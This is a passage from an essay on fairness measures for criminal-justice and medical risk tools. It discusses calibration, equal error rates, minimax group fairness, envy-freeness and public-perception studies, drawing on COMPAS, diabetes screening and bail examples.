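Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration is enough either. A bank that wanted to refuse loans to minority applicants could judge everyone by neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If applicants of different races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the bank's scores are calibrated, but it still turns away reliable borrowers who live in areas where defaults are common. This resembles redlining, which is illegal. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore want risk estimates to be as accurate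 as possible, even if that means using protected traits. Wisconsin, for example, has used separate risk tools for men and women because a single tool for both can overstate women's risk.

The law makes some of these choices harder than others. Equalising false-positive rates usually means setting a different cut-off for each race, and US courts treat a government's explicit use of race as presumptively suspect. A single cut-off avoids this problem, but a county that added race to its risk estimates to make them more accurate would face the same objection.

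In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) distinguish two reasons for wanting equal error rates. Some people consider equality a moral rule, whatever its results. Others value it because they expect it to help disadvantaged groups, and they should give it up where it does not. The paper's main example is screening for diabetes, which on average benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5 percent. If doctors screen everyone above that level, they miss 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with it. To equalise these false-negative rates at 0.7 percent, they would have to lower the threshold to 0.9 percent for white patients and raise it to 2.5 percent for Asian patients. They would then screen some white patients whose risk is too low for them to benefit on average, and fail to screen some Asian patients whose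 risk is high enough.

The case against equal error rates is stronger in medical testing than in a bail court. A patient gets both the benefit and the inconvenience of a test, so doctors can look for the risk at which the test is worthwhile for that patient. Detention harms the defendant to protect somebody else, and no medical study can show at what risk that is justified.

Diabetes researchers also have better data than recidivism researchers. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a national survey that gave every participant a blood test, so they could check doctors' diagnoses. A model trained on the diagnoses alone underestimated risk in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. No equivalent test exists for offending, so a county that chooses its policy by its consequences must estimate those consequences from arrest records that it can't check in this way.

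Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that error rates are useful for checking some tools. They cite a study in which speech recognition systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. There is no reason to expect one group's speech to be much harder to transcribe, so the gap suggests a fault, probably too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data. But groups often differ in their risk of illness or arrest, so a gap in error rates is less informative for tools that predict those risks.

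Weighing consequences does not have to mean ignoring how they are distributed. In another example, a city offers people free rides to court, because those who miss a hearing may be arrested and jailed. Black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. With a fixed budget, the city could choose between these results:

| Share of rides offered to Black residents | Black people who avoid jail | White people who avoid jail | Total |
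|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

The researchers put these options to 144 people, chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Only 19 percent preferred the option that kept the most people out of jail. An even split was the most popular choice, although it would send 20 more people to jail in total, and many respondents wanted Black residents to receive more than half of the rides. The poll was small and hypothetical, and it did not cover error rates. But it shows that people can decide how many more jailings they would accept for a more equal distribution when they are told the numbers. A county could ask residents the same kind of question about detention.

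### Protecting the group with the most errors

Making two groups equal can mean making one worse off. Broward County could have equalised its false-positive rates by giving the higher-risk label to about 320 more white defendants who would not reoffend, without benefiting any Black defendant.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that rules this out. A minimax model makes the highest group error rate as low as possible. If another model has an error rate of 35 percent in every group, the minimax model's worst group has a rate of at most 35 percent. So every group does at least as well under the minimax model, and some may do better.

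To find such a model, a computer first fits one that makes as few errors as possible overall. It then gives more weight to the groups with the most errors, fits another model, and repeats this many times. The final rule picks one of the fitted models at random for each prediction. This is harmless in many uses, but in a bail court, two defendants with identical records could get different labels by chance.

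Diana and colleagues tested the method on ProPublica's data, using 4,904 people grouped by race and by sex. With the minimax model, the worst group had an error rate of about 32.5 percent and the best about 29.5 percent. When they required equal error rates instead, every group had a higher rate, 38 to 39 percent. They measured these errors on the same people they had used to fit the models, which tends to understate the errors for new defendants. The models could use race and sex as inputs.

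The comparison counts both kinds of error together, so it does not address ProPublica's complaint. COMPAS misclassified Black and white defendants about equally often, but ProPublica objected that the kinds of error differed between the two groups. The county's plan for groups A and B is ideal by the minimax standard, even though people in group A who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be in jail as their counterparts in group B.

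Applying the standard to false positives alone does not work either, because a county can reduce the false-positive rate to zero in every group by releasing everybody. Diana and colleagues recognise this, and suggest setting a limit on false positives and then minimising all errors within it. In the ProPublica data, the model with the fewest errors overall had a false-positive rate of 37 percent in its worst group. Limiting that rate to 5 percent raised the overall error rate to 39 percent, and limiting it to zero raised the overall error rate to 44 percent. A county that gives priority to the worst-off group must still decide how many missed reoffenders it will accept to avoid a needless detention.

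### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

Long and Lippert-Rasmussen both asked whether people have reason to wish they belonged to the other group, but used the question to defend opposite measures. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) show that the answer can depend on when the question is asked.

Patty and Penn call a system envy-free if nobody would rather be in the other group before the system has classified them. In their model, people know their own circumstances and choose how to behave. Their behaviour produces an imperfect signal, such as a test result or a police report, and the system then makes one of two decisions about them. If the unwelcome decision is a punishment, a person who behaves well faces a risk of punishment equal to their group's false-positive rate, and a person who behaves badly faces a risk of one minus its false-negative rate.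 When both rates are the same in both groups, a condition called equalized odds, switching groups would not change anyone's prospects, so nobody has reason to envy the other group. Patty and Penn prove that in this model a system is envy-free exactly when it satisfies equalized odds.

The Broward labels were far from envy-free, because anyone who wanted to avoid the higher-risk label would have had a better chance as a white defendant, whether or not they were going to reoffend.

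A system is prejudice-free if nobody would rather be in the other group after receiving a decision. That preference depends on what other people infer from the decision. For example, an employer who learns that an applicant was labeled low-risk may estimate how likely the applicant is to be arrested again. If the employer also knows the applicant's race and the Broward figures, a Black applicant will look slightly riskier than a white applicant with the same label, whether the label is low-risk or high-risk. Patty and Penn prove that a system with two decisions is prejudice-free exactly when each decision is equally informative about both groups, which is predictive parity applied to both labels.

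Equalized odds and predictive parity generally conflict when base rates differ, so a system usually cannot be both envy-free and prejudice-free. In the county's plan for groups A and B, each label means the same thing in both groups, so nobody has a reason to switch groups once the labels are assigned. Before then, however, everyone in group A who wants to stay out of jail has a reason to switch to group B.

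The theorem gives a clear reason to want equal error rates, but it fits a criminal trial better than a bail hearing. In the model, people act first and the system judges them afterwards, so unequal error rates give the two groups different incentives to behave well. At a bail hearing, the risk score comes before the behaviour it predicts.

The result also assumes that people's preferences do not depend on their group. If a month in jail does more damage to Black defendants than to white ones, equal rates do not remove the reason for envy. The result holds only when there are two possible decisions. Patty and Penn prove that with three or more, a system can give similar people in both groups the same reasons to behave well without having equal error rates. Many judges can release a defendant, release him under supervision or detain him, so the result does not cover their choice.

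### Asking the people affected

Another approach is to ask people which measure they consider fair. *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison and colleagues, 2020) asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of models for granting bail. Each model equalised one property between racial groups and let another differ. Participants tended to prefer equal false-positive rates to equal accuracy, but a substantial minority strongly preferred the opposite.

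Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) reached a different result in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. In their experiments, which included predictions of reoffending, demographic parity came closest to people's judgements. The county's plan would fall far short of demographic parity, since it detains 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The two studies gave participants different choices, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the way a county framed the question could change which measure the public favoured.

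People may also change their minds after discussion. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Value Cards*, tried this with 56 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They used ProPublica's data on 1,500 Black and 1,500 white defendants to build eight models with different strengths, and summarised each model's results on a digital card. One model classified 70 percent of defendants correctly. Its false-positive rate was 15 percent for Black defendants and 6 percent for white defendants, and its false-negative rate was 57 percent for Black defendants and 77 percent for white defendants.

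The students worked in 14 teams, each of which had to recommend a model. In eight of the teams, students also played roles with assigned priorities:

| Role | Priority |
|---|---|
| Judge | High accuracy |
| Defendant | A low false-positive rate |
| Community member | A low false-negative rate |
| Fairness advocate | Small differences between Black and white defendants |

Ten of the 14 teams agreed on a model. One of them started from the presumption of innocence and therefore gave the false-positive rate a lot of weight. A team that failed to agree wrote that it had "no objective basis" for ranking one error above the other. The students also became less attached to single measures, with the average number they considered important rising from 2.3 before the exercise to 2.8 afterwards. However, some said that having a role made them more stubborn, and one felt "defensive" on behalf of their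 character.

The exercise cannot show what judges or defendants want, because the researchers decided in advance what each role would want. A real judge might care more about avoiding blame for a released defendant's crime than about accuracy, and a real defendant might have children who need protection from somebody else. Only two of the students were Black. Shen and colleagues present the roles as a starting point for teaching and suggest that later versions draw on the communities concerned. Still, most teams agreed on a model without first agreeing on a single right measure.

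### Is comparing groups the wrong place to start?

In his later *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that any choice between fairness measures would address what is most wrong with these systems. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People could still question whether a court may jail someone for what they might do. Some critics say that this fails to respect defendants as responsible for their own choices. Defendants might also be unable to understand or challenge the score. Equal error rates would not resolve these objections, which are about what the state owes every defendant.

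Narayanan also argues that a tool's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people. He quotes research on Kentucky, where the introduction of risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this difference in how judges responded to them.

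This is a strong argument against considering only error rates, but a weaker one against considering them at all. A defendant can object both that nobody should be detained because of a forecast and that the forecasts harm his group more. Attention to disparities has also brought some improvements. In one of Narayanan's own examples, Durham's police changed their risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He and his co-authors on a fairness textbook regard differences in error rates as meaningful warning signs, but would not require a tool to eliminate those differences.

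The impossibility theorems show that certain statistics cannot all be equal. In *The Myth in the Methodology* (2018), Ben Green and Lily Hu similarly argue that this settles nothing about fairness until someone shows that fairness consists in those statistics. They are right that the proofs do not make fairness impossible, but the proofs do limit what a county can promise, whatever it calls the measures. No technical guarantee of fairness could make a cut-off neutral, because every cut-off gives up some people's liberty for other people's safety. Green (2018) describes a common assumption to the contrary, that such guarantees can turn risk scores into neutral tools.

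Any court that detains people because of their risk must still choose a cut-off. If it uses a score, it must decide how high a score justifies detention. Without a score, its judges make the same decision case by case but don't state it.

Narayanan agrees that the question matters, and says that most researchers who compare policies avoid it. He cites a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and others simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Either would be an improvement, but Kleinberg and others left the choice between them to society. Narayanan prefers the approach of Stevenson and Mayson, who asked people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a crime.

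Officials may find it hard to answer such a question in the abstract. Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators cannot rank values such as freedom and security in general. In his view, they discover what they value by choosing between particular policies, and can often agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is best. The student teams seem to have worked in much the same way.

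A county could do this by comparing two cut-offs. In Broward, raising the COMPAS cut-off from 5 to 8 makes false positives much rarer in both groups, but most of the people who reoffend are then not labelled higher-risk. An official may be able to judge which of these results is better without being able to say how many needless detentions are as bad as one missed offence.
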